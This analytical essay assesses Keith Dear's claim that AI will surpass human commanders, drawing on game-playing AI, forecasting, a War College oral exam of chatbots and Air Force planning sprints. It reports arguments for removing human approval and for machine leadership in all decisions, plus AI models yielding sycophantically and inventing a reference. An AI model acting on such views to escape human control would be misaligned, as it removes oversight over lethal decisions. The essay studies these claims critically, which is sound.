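# Keith Dear's argument that AI will outperform human commanders in strategy and command

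## Who Keith Dear is and what he claims about machine command

Keith Dear is a British former intelligence officer who runs Cassi, a company that sells AI for strategy and forecasting. Since 2019 he has argued that AI will outperform human commanders at deciding what armed forces should do, and that people will hand over most military decisions as a result. This view is fairly common about drones and missile defences, but Dear also applies it to headquarters, including the people who plan whole wars.

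The formal military term is command and control, which *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, an article sceptical of views like Dear's, defines as "the authority and direction assigned to a commander". In this debate, command means both that authority and the work of deciding what the forces should do. Armed forces divide this work into three levels. At the tactical level, commanders fight single engagements, such as an air battle or an assault on a village. The operational level links engagements into a campaign. At the strategic level, governments and their senior officers use force to reach political ends, and must consider whether a campaign is worth fighting. A program that wins dogfights succeeds at the tactical level, but this does not show that it could choose where to open a second front. Much of the disagreement with Dear is over how far tactical success is evidence that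 AI could succeed at the higher levels.

"The loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. A person on the loop supervises and can step in. With a person out of the loop, the machine decides and acts without a person approving each decision. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that technology had already driven a "long retreat" from the first of these. His two extremes were the guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles, where speed rules out human approval, and the launch of strategic nuclear weapons, where a missile's flight of twenty minutes or so still leaves someone time to think. Dear's claim matters in the area between these extremes, where most of command lies.

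### Career and commercial interest

Dear introduced himself to the same Lords committee as a "former 18-year intelligence officer". King's College London, where he took a master's degree, lists deployments to Iraq, Afghanistan (three times), Abkhazia and Mali. It also lists an exchange posting with the US Air Force as a specialist on the Russian air force. He also has a doctorate in experimental psychology from Oxford.

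Dear went from the RAF to Downing Street as an expert adviser to the Prime Minister, and worked on the Integrated Review, the government's restatement of its foreign and defence policy. He led the rewrite in 2020, according to DSEI's *Keith Dear*, a speaker page for the London arms fair. But Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal who gave evidence beside him at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), described him as part of the writing team. After Downing Street, Dear set up and led a £22 million Centre for Cognitive Technologies at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, according to Clare Hall's *Keith Dear*, his Cambridge college's profile of him. He is still a reservist, a group captain with 601 Squadron.

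Dear's company, Cassi, sells AI for strategy, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that machines do strategy better than people. "I would say this, wouldn't I, given what my business does," he told the House of Commons Defence Committee, then argued that tactics, strategy and resilience are all forms of prediction. He went on to say that Cassi deploys the world's leading forecasting model, ahead of those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it performs at the level of superforecasters, the small group of people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In that answer, his argument is hard to separate from his description of the product. But Dear was making the core of the case in 2019, as a serving wing commander and years before Cassi, so the business doesn't explain where the idea came from, though it may well affect how strongly he puts it.

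### Four predictions from 2019

Dear's first compact statement of the argument is *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, published in 2019 in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Dear and Hossaini introduced that issue of the journal in *The AI Special Issue* (2019). Dear predicted four changes.

- **Earlier intervention.** Predictive analytics would let a state act long before a crisis ripens. He called this "cognitive manoeuvre".
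- **People leaving the loop.** Machines would outperform humans in one domain after another, and so force them to take themselves out.
- **Advice that is correct but hard to explain.**
- **More rigour, in the short term.** To compare their own view with a machine's, decision-makers would have to spell out the mental model behind it.

In *More Science, Less Art*, a companion viewpoint published the same year in the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review*, Dear gave an example of earlier intervention. Intelligence staffs traditionally watch for moving tanks and recalled personnel. Dear suggested that political leaders' speech might give them more warning, since research had linked how black-and-white a leader's language is to the likelihood of war.

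Dear illustrated his argument about rigour with his former job as an intelligence officer. An officer scans the titles of hundreds of reports, picks out 30 or 40 on a good day, and sets aside 10 to 20 to read closely, looking for whatever fits or breaks a pattern. To automate that work, someone must first write down what the officer is looking for, which itself makes the process more rigorous. Dear thought that language models could take over much of the task and deliver useful reports "with no human in the analytical loop". He saw this use early, only months after OpenAI had held back a model because it wrote too convincingly.

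He wanted the same discipline for commanders. T. E. Lawrence had written that nine-tenths of tactics can be taught from books, while the last, irrational tenth is like a kingfisher flashing across a pool. Dear denied that the last tenth is irrational. In his view, the commander has either worked out the odds differently from everyone else or reasoned better about what the enemy expects, and can explain that reasoning in both cases. A junior officer can then criticize the plan without making it a personal attack on the general.

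In his list of four, Dear requires human commanders to make their reasoning explicit so that others can test it, but to accept a machine's advice on its record, even if the advice is opaque. His later work never quite resolves this tension. Relying on the record is fair when it is long and the cases are alike, as in sorting intelligence reports, but wars are fewer and differ more from one another.

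### How the claim grew

In 2019 Dear wrote mostly about analysis and staff work, with a commander still in charge. By May 2020 he had moved closer to the commander's own decisions. In an interview that month, Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military*, he described the Prussian general staff as an early attempt at artificial intelligence. The Prussians kept losing, so they stopped waiting for another Frederick the Great and built headquarters out of narrow, specialised jobs, a system meant to produce "a thousand Napoleons". He said AI is an attempt to do the same thing.

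He then brought up AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016 with moves no human had considered. He imagined a machine in a strategic headquarters that was usually right in wargames and recommended an equally strange move. He asked, "Do we risk lives?" but did not answer the question.

In 2023 Dear told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that armed forces should test how often people and machines make mistakes in the same situation. If the machine wrongly strikes less often and also wrongly holds back less often, he said, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority" to it. He thought a bereaved parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for leaving a person in charge. The test suits targeting, where testers can count errors over many trials in a simulator, but not campaign planning, because each campaign is fought only once.

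In June 2024, Dear and the former army officer Al Brown published *Ready for a Fight* on the British military website Wavell Room. It set out five "provocations" about defence reform. The fifth was that the future is uncrewed, and that the role of humans in warfare "at all levels" will change far more than most people assume. As evidence, they cited a flight a month earlier in which an AI flew an F-16 through mock dogfights with the US Secretary of the Air Force on board. They concluded that narrow AI, meaning systems that beat people at one task, was already enough to make pilots redundant. The claim about warfare "at all levels" goes well beyond this tactical finding.

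Dear (2024) set out the fullest version of his argument in *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a December 2024 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. He described 2035 to 2050 as a time of "machine-leadership in all decisions", including in war, and predicted that opposition to taking people out of the loop would come to look "anachronistic and backward". He now answered the question from 2020 at the top level as well, writing that it would be "too risky to take authority away from the superintelligent machine". People would still set aims and limits. Dear expected most wars to be long, with chance and friction (Clausewitz's word for the accidents and delays that make simple things hard) as present as ever.

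Dear extends his claim from piloting aircraft to making decisions in a war cabinet by relying on the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. His claim about machine leadership is conditional on the premise that a technology able to outperform people in all tasks will probably exist before 2035 or shortly after. If a reader doubts that date, or doubts that such a system would be good at war, the F-16 example gives them no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

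Dear has not softened his position since. In September 2025, the DSEI arms fair listed him in a session on "decision-centric warfare". An interview that October, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Cassi CEO Dr. Keith Dear* (2025), covered how militaries should prepare for AGI and the importance of human control over autonomous weapons. The emphasis on human control seems hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, unless control means setting limits in advance. In February 2026, he listed for the House of Commons Defence Committee the games and contests that people had thought AI would never win, from chess to the mathematics olympiad. He said people now say the same of judgement, and "that is the next thing that will fall". *Start-up chief frames AI as major geopolitical force* (Ehlen, 2026) reports that in June he told a conference of insurance and risk managers that society still fails to grasp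 the scale of the change.

*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) makes a similar argument but goes further than Dear on timing. It predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars fought after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will be defeated.

### Probabilities and AGI dates

In the December 2024 paper, Dear follows many of his predictions with a figure in square brackets, his own estimate of how likely each is. He put 60% on more technological progress between then and 2035 than in all earlier human history, and 40% on automation freeing nations by 2050 from depending on people to create wealth and fill their armies. He put 95% on AI remaining "the servant and not the master". Dear includes some events he thinks less likely than not, because he believes a 35% chance of something drastic is still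 worth planning for. He hopes the figures will prompt readers to work out their own.

This is better than writing that something "may" happen, since readers can later check the forecaster's record. But they can only do so when the forecast has a clear test and a date, and there is no agreed measure of all the progress in human history. When an MP pressed him in 2026 for the chance of Britain entering a major conventional war, Dear told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it was around 20%, up from about 10% a few years before. He named no period, though a 20% chance over one year would be a far greater risk than the same chance over two decades. The December paper gives no probability for its boldest claim, about machine leadership in all decisions.

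Dear prefers crowd forecasts of when AGI will arrive to his own, because he thinks pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than those of individual experts. Both 2024 papers use crowd forecasts, but their dates differ. The later paper takes its forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public.

| Grade of AI | Wavell Room, June 2024 | Dear, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
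| Weak AGI (better than about three-quarters of people at cognitive tasks) | January 2027 | 2027 |
| Oracle AGI (equals or beats everyone at cognitive tasks) | February 2028 | 21 months after weak AGI, before the end of 2029 |
| Superintelligence | August 2029, cognitive tasks only | 2032, physical tasks included |
| Strong AGI (human-level thinking plus robotics) | 2032 | not listed |

The apparent slip from 2029 to 2032 is largely a change of definition, because "superintelligence" in the December paper includes bodily skills that the June list had put under strong AGI. But the forecast for oracle AGI did move. The December paper puts superintelligence in 2032, 4.3 years after weak AGI, so weak AGI would have to arrive in autumn 2027 or later. Oracle AGI then falls in mid-2029 at the earliest, well over a year later than in June. Both papers describe the forecasts as "trending closer to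 the present day", which may have been true over several years but was not true of the oracle AGI forecast between June and December.

The December paper also misreports a survey of AI researchers. Dear says the researchers saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060", but thirteen years before 2060 is 2047. He uses the 2040 date to place human-level machine intelligence in the first five years of his 2035–50 period, whereas the corrected date puts it near the end.

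As of December 2026, the earliest of these dates, January 2027 for weak AGI, is a month away, and people have begun to argue over whether it has already happened. On the morning Dear gave evidence in February, *Nature* carried a claim that AGI had been achieved, which he called "quite a bold statement". He defined AGI that day as an AI that outperforms "most or perhaps all humans" in every cognitive domain. The difference between "most" and "all" is also the difference between the first two rows of the table.

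In that session he relied more on a trend than on crowd-forecast dates. He told the House of Commons Defence Committee that models could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2023 and tasks that take an hour by 2025, and that by 2029 they would complete tasks that take a full working year. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or eleven doublings from one hour. At the recent pace he cited, one doubling every four months, that takes a little under four years, which fits his date. At the earlier pace he also mentioned, one doubling every seven months, it takes more than six years, until 2031 or 2032. Both dates fall before the period in which he expects machines to lead.

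## Command as prediction, and the objection from uncertainty

Dear's case for machine command starts from the claim that deciding what forces should do is mostly forecasting. If so, the best forecaster should decide, and that may be a machine. He makes this case in pieces, across several papers and interviews.

Dear starts from the idea that the purpose of war is to change what people do. He takes this from Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of nuclear strategy, who held that violence serves to influence somebody's behaviour unless it is sport or revenge. The target might be a platoon on a hill or a government refusing to surrender. Dear applies the idea even to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where he thinks the point was the effect on Japan's leaders rather than the physical destruction. This view is close to orthodox, though it has marginal exceptions. For example, a navy that sinks the enemy's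 fleet is better off whatever the enemy then decides.

He adds that behaviour is predictable in the sense that one can estimate how likely it is. His best evidence comes from Afghanistan. Dear recalled that in 2008 intelligence staff in the NATO-led force relied heavily on an opinion survey that grouped the country into a few huge regions, even though local feuds drove the war. He preferred the research in *Small Wars, Big Data*, a 2018 book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. One study in the book covered 250 villages and found that aid projects reduced violence only after twelve months of steady work, and only where violence had been moderate to begin with. An officer with aid money to spend could use that finding, but it required data from 250 villages, and a government deciding whether to invade has no such sample.

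If behaviour is probabilistic, a plan is a bet on those probabilities. Dear illustrated this on The NeuralPod, a machine-learning podcast, with the example of reaching for a cup of coffee, which involves predicting that the coffee is cool enough to drink. He had recently burnt his tongue, so he revised his estimate and waited. He said that tactics, operational plans and strategies are also predictions, but on a larger scale and over a longer time.

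If command is prediction, whoever forecasts better would command better, and Dear cites his company's results as evidence that AI forecasts better. He told The NeuralPod that Cassi's AI is 75% accurate and people are 50% accurate. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing the questions, since random guessing would also average 50% on yes-or-no questions. He also described a client whose staff thought an event was very slightly unlikely, while the AI put it at 96% likely. The staff accepted the AI's view once they saw how often such events had happened before. Dear presented this as a success but didn't say whether the event happened.

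Even a very good forecaster can only compare the plans it is given. Someone still has to devise those plans and decide which outcomes are worth having, and the second task requires judgement rather than prediction. Dear's evidence that machines can devise plans comes from games. He also argues that current commanders are worse at their job than they believe.

### The case against intuition

Dear's main complaint about commanders is that nobody measures how often their judgements prove right. He wrote in 2019 that senior officers who appeal to "military judgement" are relying on rules of thumb and biases picked up in earlier wars. As part of the same complaint, he rejects T. E. Lawrence's comparison of a general's intuition to the flash of a kingfisher, arguing that a brilliant stroke is a calculation the commander can spell out. On The NeuralPod he cited the biologist Robert Trivers, who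 argued that people evolved to deceive themselves so as to deceive others better. If so, a general's confidence in a plan is poor evidence that it will work. Dear also credits Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts over two decades and found that those with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

Dear and a colleague, John Hetherington, made a similar complaint about Britain's official terrorism threat level. Dear said the level had for years implied about a 75% chance of an attack, yet attacks did not happen on three days out of four. He granted that this depends on how the forecast is defined. A 75% chance of an attack within a year is consistent with almost every day passing without one, so the problem may be the missing time limit as much as the forecasting.

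People who see war as an art rather than a science might object to Dear's argument. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* traces this division to Clausewitz, who stressed the psychology of war and so saw tactics as an art, and his contemporary Jomini, whose more probabilistic approach leaned towards science. Dear replied that he doesn't hold the position they object to. He wants commanders to combine open, logical argument with data. His model is Bridgewater, the investment firm whose founder, Ray Dalio, made staff set out the assumptions behind every decision.

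Dear knew that air forces had relied on this kind of science before, with bad results. In the 1990s the American air-power theorist John Warden pictured the enemy as a body that bombing could blind or paralyse. Effects-based operations, a more moderate doctrine, asked planners to name the purpose of an attack and then estimate its first-, second- and third-order consequences. Planners came to treat their third-order estimates as if they were as precise as the bombs, and Dear thinks this contributed to the chaos in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, banned the term "effects-based operations".

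Dear accepts that the doctrine needed correcting but thinks the ban went too far. In his experience, some senior officers then stopped predicting the outcomes of attacks and relied on gut feeling instead. He would rather they had kept making predictions and learned why some were wrong.

I think this is the most persuasive part of his case, because an officer who writes down what an attack should achieve can check afterwards whether it did. But it is an argument for scoring forecasts, which a human staff could do without AI. Dear himself wrote that the RAF should limit "natural stupidity" before it introduced AI. Staffs may also focus on whatever they can count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, draws on Clausewitz to warn against relying too much on quantitative metrics, and the history of effects-based operations suggests this warning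 is justified.

### Moves no human would choose

In games, machines have shown that they can find plans as well as rank them. According to Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, AlphaGo estimated the odds that a human would play its most famous move against Lee Sedol at 1 in 10,000. Lee left the room after the move. But both players can see everything in Go, which makes it a poor model of war. In his 2024 paper, Dear drew on two later DeepMind programs that had to cope with hidden information.

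Dear takes AlphaStar as evidence that AI can plan for the long term under uncertainty. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a computer game in which each side builds an economy and an army in real time and sees little of what the other is doing. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment. Dear also cites DeepNash as evidence that AI can "master uncertainty" and balance competing outcomes. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, so attacking is also a way to learn what the opponent has.

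Dear also argues that machines can outdo people at recursive reasoning, which means working out what an opponent thinks you think. In 2023 he told a podcast run by Janes, the defence intelligence company, that people manage six or seven levels of it, while a machine has no practical limit. The extra depth is useful only against an opponent who reasons as deeply. For example, a general who avoids the obvious mountain pass because he assumes the enemy expects him there gains nothing if the enemy never thought about passes.

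Scharre gives the games argument some independent support. In the battle games StarCraft II and Dota 2, both sides have units of the same speed and strength, so any advantage must come from handling information and making decisions. He concludes that machines can dramatically outperform people in command and control. He also describes the limits of OpenAI's Dota 2 program. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but engineers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model whenever the game's developer added characters or changed the map. When OpenAI let an audience pick a weak team for the program, it stuck to its familiar tactics and played badly.

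Game-playing programs learn from huge numbers of matches, under fixed rules, each ending in a clear win or loss. In war, the enemy deliberately changes the rules, the two sides may disagree about who won, and neither can replay the same position. Machines' superiority at Go also turned out to be less secure than it looked. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, cite a February 2023 news report of a man beating a machine at the game.

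Dear also uses Go to suggest how wars might end. AlphaGo, which he mistakenly calls AlphaZero, resigned a game to Lee Sedol when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20%. Dear imagines states setting a similar threshold for giving up a war, and he puts Imperial Japan's close to zero. But AlphaGo could estimate its chances because it had played so many games, and a war cabinet would have no such record to draw on.

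### Simulation in place of repeated wars

Dear proposes simulation as a substitute for the missing trials. His 2024 paper describes a "Nash engine" that would forecast from nanoseconds to years ahead, using digital twins, detailed computer copies of parts of the real world. He acknowledges that the Pentagon spent heavily on simulation in the 1980s and that the results never quite lived up to their promise. He also notes that combat models can be non-monotonic, meaning that a change that should help one side, such as reinforcements, makes it do worse.

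Another objection is the "base of sand" problem, which Dear describes as small errors adding up as a model grows. If a campaign forecast depends on twenty independent estimates, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The phrase "base of sand" comes from a 1991 RAND paper by Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, who made the more basic criticism that combat models rested on too little research and data. More computing power can help with the accumulation of errors, but it cannot supply data about wars that nobody has fought.

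Dear expects better AI, quantum computing and constant checking against observed results to overcome these problems. That seems plausible at the tactical level, since a long war produces thousands of drone strikes to check a model against, but it produces very few strategic decisions such as whether to open a second front.

Dear concedes that uncertainty in war is "irreducible" and that machines may only "better bound" it. For example, a human staff might promise victory in weeks, while a machine might estimate an 80% chance that the war would last between three months and two years. If the machine's ranges proved reliable, a government could plan around them, though it still wouldn't know when the war would end. Dear also estimates a 90% chance that the quick knock-out blow will remain an illusion.

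This concession makes Dear harder to refute, because uncertainty hurts human commanders too and a sceptic has to show that it hurts machines more. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, tries to show this using the "observe, orient, decide, act" decision cycle devised by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Orienting means making sense of observations, and Johnson thinks people do it with perception, emotion and rules of thumb that machine learning lacks. In a non-linear world, where a small cause can have a large effect, he expects human sense-making to become more important as AI spreads.

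Non-linearity alone doesn't prove Johnson's case, because weather is non-linear too and computers forecast it better than people do for several days ahead. His case depends on people coping better than machines in new situations. The commanders who wrongly expected to paralyse the insurgents in Iraq give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Induction and abduction

Hunter and Bowen offer a reason why people might cope with uncertainty better than AI. They argue that command needs abductive logic, while machine learning uses inductive logic. In their view, neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power will not fix the problem at the tactical or strategic level. Dear is one of the writers they address. Five of their endnotes cite his 2019 RUSI article, including one in their discussion of Go programs and one in their discussion of induction.

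Induction means generalising from past cases. If bridging equipment has arrived at a river before each of the last ten crossings, an intelligence officer who sees it arrive again predicts a crossing. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best accounts for a few clues. Suppose the bridging equipment arrives, but the enemy's artillery stays silent and no field hospitals appear. The officer may infer that the enemy wants her to expect a crossing here and will attack elsewhere, because that would explain all three facts.

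In their notes, they also call undecidability the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to produce such problems. But undecidability limits people as much as machines. It is also a limit on perfect play, and a commander only has to play better than the enemy.

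The argument about abduction was aimed at narrow AI, since general AI, according to one of the notes, exists only in science fiction. The argument is much harder to apply to the language models of 2026. Training such a model is inductive, in that it learns to predict text from examples, but that doesn't mean everything the trained model does is inductive. A current model told about the bridging equipment, the silent guns and the missing hospitals will suggest a feint. The philosopher Luciana Parisi, whose work is discussed in *The Incalculability of the Generated Text*, holds that machine learning already relies on abduction as well as induction. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could say that the model has only read about feints, but the same is true of most officers.

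Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, restate the objection for generative AI, with an example from the US Army War College. In July 2025, student strategists had to propose American policy in a scenario involving a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, a military AI system that ran on GPT-4o. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's responses didn't either. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this omission to the design of such models, which they argue makes them unable to reason abductively.

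I don't think the example is strong enough evidence for that conclusion. The students missed Taiwan as well, which doesn't mean that students are incapable of abduction. It was one exercise with a model that was already more than a year old, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise does show that a model may fail to widen a discussion that its users have framed too narrowly, which is a practical worry for any headquarters.

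### The War College examination

A newer study from the same college, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton 2026), gave four commercial models a mock version of the oral examination that its senior officers take after their core courses. Eight faculty members, in three panels, questioned the models aloud in February and March 2026. They asked two or three questions from the official list of twelve, on subjects such as allied strategy and military culture, and followed up as they would with a student. The models had no course materials. The panels marked the models on integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

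| Model | Mean mark (maximum 4.33) | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 3.98 | A |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ |

All four models passed on their combined grades, but ChatGPT's lowest category mark was equivalent to a B-minus, and a student needs at least a B in all three categories. Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating officers, and one compared the best performance to the top students of the past five years. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the test used 57 marks from only eight people, who often marked the same session three times. The examiners also knew they were marking AI models.

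The follow-up questions exposed more weaknesses than the opening answers did. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum, which it had never seen. Every model's answers got worse as the session went on, but Gemini's voice also became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, so the voice software may have caused some of the decline. When asked to choose a regional command to discuss, all four models picked the Indo-Pacific. Boyce and colleagues suspect that this reflected the amount of public writing about the region more than strategic judgement. That is a fair point for the sceptics, because commanders also need advice about wars that few people have written about.

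The models also gave way when challenged. Claude answered "Of course. You're right" when told of a planning error. Students sometimes do this too, but it is a particular problem for Dear. He wants machine advice partly because junior officers find it hard to contradict a general, and a model that gives way to senior officers would not help with that.

The results are still evidence that machines can handle strategic ideas. General commercial products with no special preparation performed about as well as officers with decades of service. Boyce and colleagues caution that the examination tests a grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with lives at stake. It doesn't test forecasting either. The examiners rewarded answers that sounded well informed and well argued, and Dear complains that people trust generals for the same reason. To meet Dear's standard, the college would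 have to ask the models for dated predictions and mark them once the dates had passed.

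## Speed, human-machine teams and the objection from friction

Dear also expects machines to command because they can consider more options than people and choose between them faster. He told the Janes podcast that machine learning can search a range of sources no person could cover, in addition to its advantage in recursive reasoning. In planning, a wider search produces more courses of action, the options a staff prepares for its commander. A bomber, for example, can approach a target from several directions, and each route needs different tankers, jammers and reconnaissance. A machine can work out hundreds of these combinations, where a hurried staff might manage two or three.

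The argument from speed is that a side which waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. In his 2024 paper, Dear imagines machines explaining trade-offs to human leaders, who accept or reject them. He thinks machines will fight each other too fast for this to work at the tactical level. If one side's drones need permission to fire and the other side's don't, the drones that wait will keep reacting too late.

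On the podcast, Dear also complained about delay in adopting the technology. He said China has talked about "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2011, while Western governments have insisted on a human in the loop and debated ethics. But a government could adopt the technology faster without taking anyone out of the loop.

Speed matters most when a decision has to be made in seconds. A government may spend weeks deciding whether to open a second front, so a machine that answers in a minute offers little advantage unless its answer is also better. At the strategic level, Dear's case therefore depends much more on the quality of machine decisions than on their speed.

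### The Nash engine

Dear combines speed and search in the Nash engine, his proposed forecasting simulation, which would run on live data from the battlefield. The name recalls John Nash, the mathematician who studied contests in which each side's best move depends on the other's. Besides forecasting the enemy's moves, the engine would work out what equipment would beat them. Dear describes a cycle with four stages:

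1. Soldiers, scientists, companies and officials submit questions, and sensors at the front collect data to answer them.
2. New data, intelligence and simulation results keep changing the questions.
3. An automated laboratory proposes new materials and designs and runs experiments on them.
4. Automated factories build the results, and the engine directs how the finished weapons form up to attack or defend.

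Dear and Brown had described the industrial half of this cycle in their Wavell Room article. They wanted factories to produce version 1.1 of a weapon within weeks, days or even hours of version 1 reaching the front. They also proposed judging weapons by their cost per dollar of damage. On one Ukrainian manufacturer's figures, two drones costing up to $2,500 each can destroy a $2.5 million tank, which is 0.2 cents per dollar of damage. Destroying the same tank with five artillery shells at $8,000 each costs 1.6 cents per dollar of damage.

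Dear's later paper improves on this measure by scoring damage according to how much it raises the chance of winning, since an easy kill in a quiet sector may not raise it at all. But the engine could not rank anything without a reliable estimate of that chance, and strategic decisions are too rare to provide one.

### Centaur chess and human-machine teams

Many officers who reject full automation hope for human-machine teams, in which people and AI systems share the thinking. Dear sees these teams as a passing stage. At present, AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so each has something to contribute. He argues that once AGI arrives, people will have no advantage left and will only hold the machine back. His evidence is centaur chess, in which a person plays with the help of a program. He says a program playing alone now beats the pair, but he gives no source.

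Chess history partly supports Dear. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and centaur chess, in which people and programs play as a team, became a popular argument for human-machine teams. Programs have become far stronger since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws. That suggests people add very little, but it doesn't show that they make the machine worse, because a player with enough time can accept every move the program suggests.

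In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Blair Wilcox still use chess as evidence for human-machine teams, saying that a human and a machine play better together than either does alone. But they concede that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human "does not add any value". This fits Dear's claim about tactical speed better than their general claim about chess.

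Research on other tasks explains why a human-machine team can do worse than its better member would alone. The human helps only by knowing when to overrule the machine. Suppose a machine gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and an officer overrules it 20 times. If the officer corrects five of the machine's ten mistakes but reverses 15 correct answers, the team gets 80 right.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, human-AI pairs beat people working alone but did worse than the better of the two partners. The pairs tended to fall short of the better partner when making decisions, and did better when creating content. Pairing improved results when people alone were better than the AI at the task, and worsened them when the AI alone was better.

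This is good evidence for Dear, and stronger than his chess example. It suggests that human supervision could become a handicap as machines improve, even if the supervisors are competent. But the experiments mostly covered short tasks with clear answers, and some pairs worked well despite the average result. Planning also involves both kinds of work, since a staff has to create courses of action before a commander chooses one.

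### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and machines at planning in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says that six company teams and one Air Force team brought software to the third experiment, in autumn 2025, and that American, Canadian and British operators took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes routine tasks, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and less familiar ones, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting navy vessel.

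An earlier sprint that summer tackled the narrower problem of matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the results to The War Zone, which reported them in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| | Summer 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Human time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
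| Courses of action | 10 by machine, 3 by people | More from at least one tool than from people, but no count given |
| Viable options, machine | Not all, no percentage given | 97% for the best tool |
| Viable options, people | No percentage given | 48% |

The autumn figures imply an error rate of 3% for the best tool and 52% for people, where an error is a plan that fails the Air Force's test of being "viable and tactically valid". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain the test as whether the plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so a plan can pass it and still lose to a clever enemy.

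The set-up also partly explains the gap between 97% and 48%. The winning tool's developers had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that their software could read them. The operators had an hour to solve problems outside their usual training, while organisers deliberately put them under stress. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal data. But the problems were new to the software too, as Breaking Defense points out, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. That is a real advantage, since staffs also face unfamiliar problems in war.

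The experiment's simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather matters because in the summer sprint the software had suggested infrared-guided weapons for use in cloud. The experiment also covered only the production of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the six company tools was ready for operational use.

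DASH is good evidence for Dear's claims about speed and search, but it doesn't test his claim that human-machine teams are temporary. That test would compare machines with people who use machines, but the published autumn figures compare machines with people alone. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. If operators can reliably improve such drafts, the team is still worth having. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint that used ambiguous problems and changed the rules of engagement as people worked. Those conditions are closer to real command, but the account gives no times or error rates.

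The summer sprint also showed that generating many options can create work for the commander. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. The software therefore has to discard nearly all the solutions before the officer reads any, so it makes much of the decision even when a person formally makes the final choice.

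### The case for lasting teams

Supporters of human-machine teams have to explain how people will notice that a machine is wrong. A wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf watched at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 shows the difficulty. At the start of the game, which was set in the Pacific, the organisers discouraged a team from using Donovan, the AI system from the college's Taiwan exercise. When the organisers allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but took no account of limited resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

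The players showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dear could use the episode as evidence that people supervise machines badly. But the machine's plan was also bad, and without the players nobody would have caught the mistake. The episode involved a single team using a model that is now old, so it is better evidence about how to train staffs than about whether human-machine teams will last.

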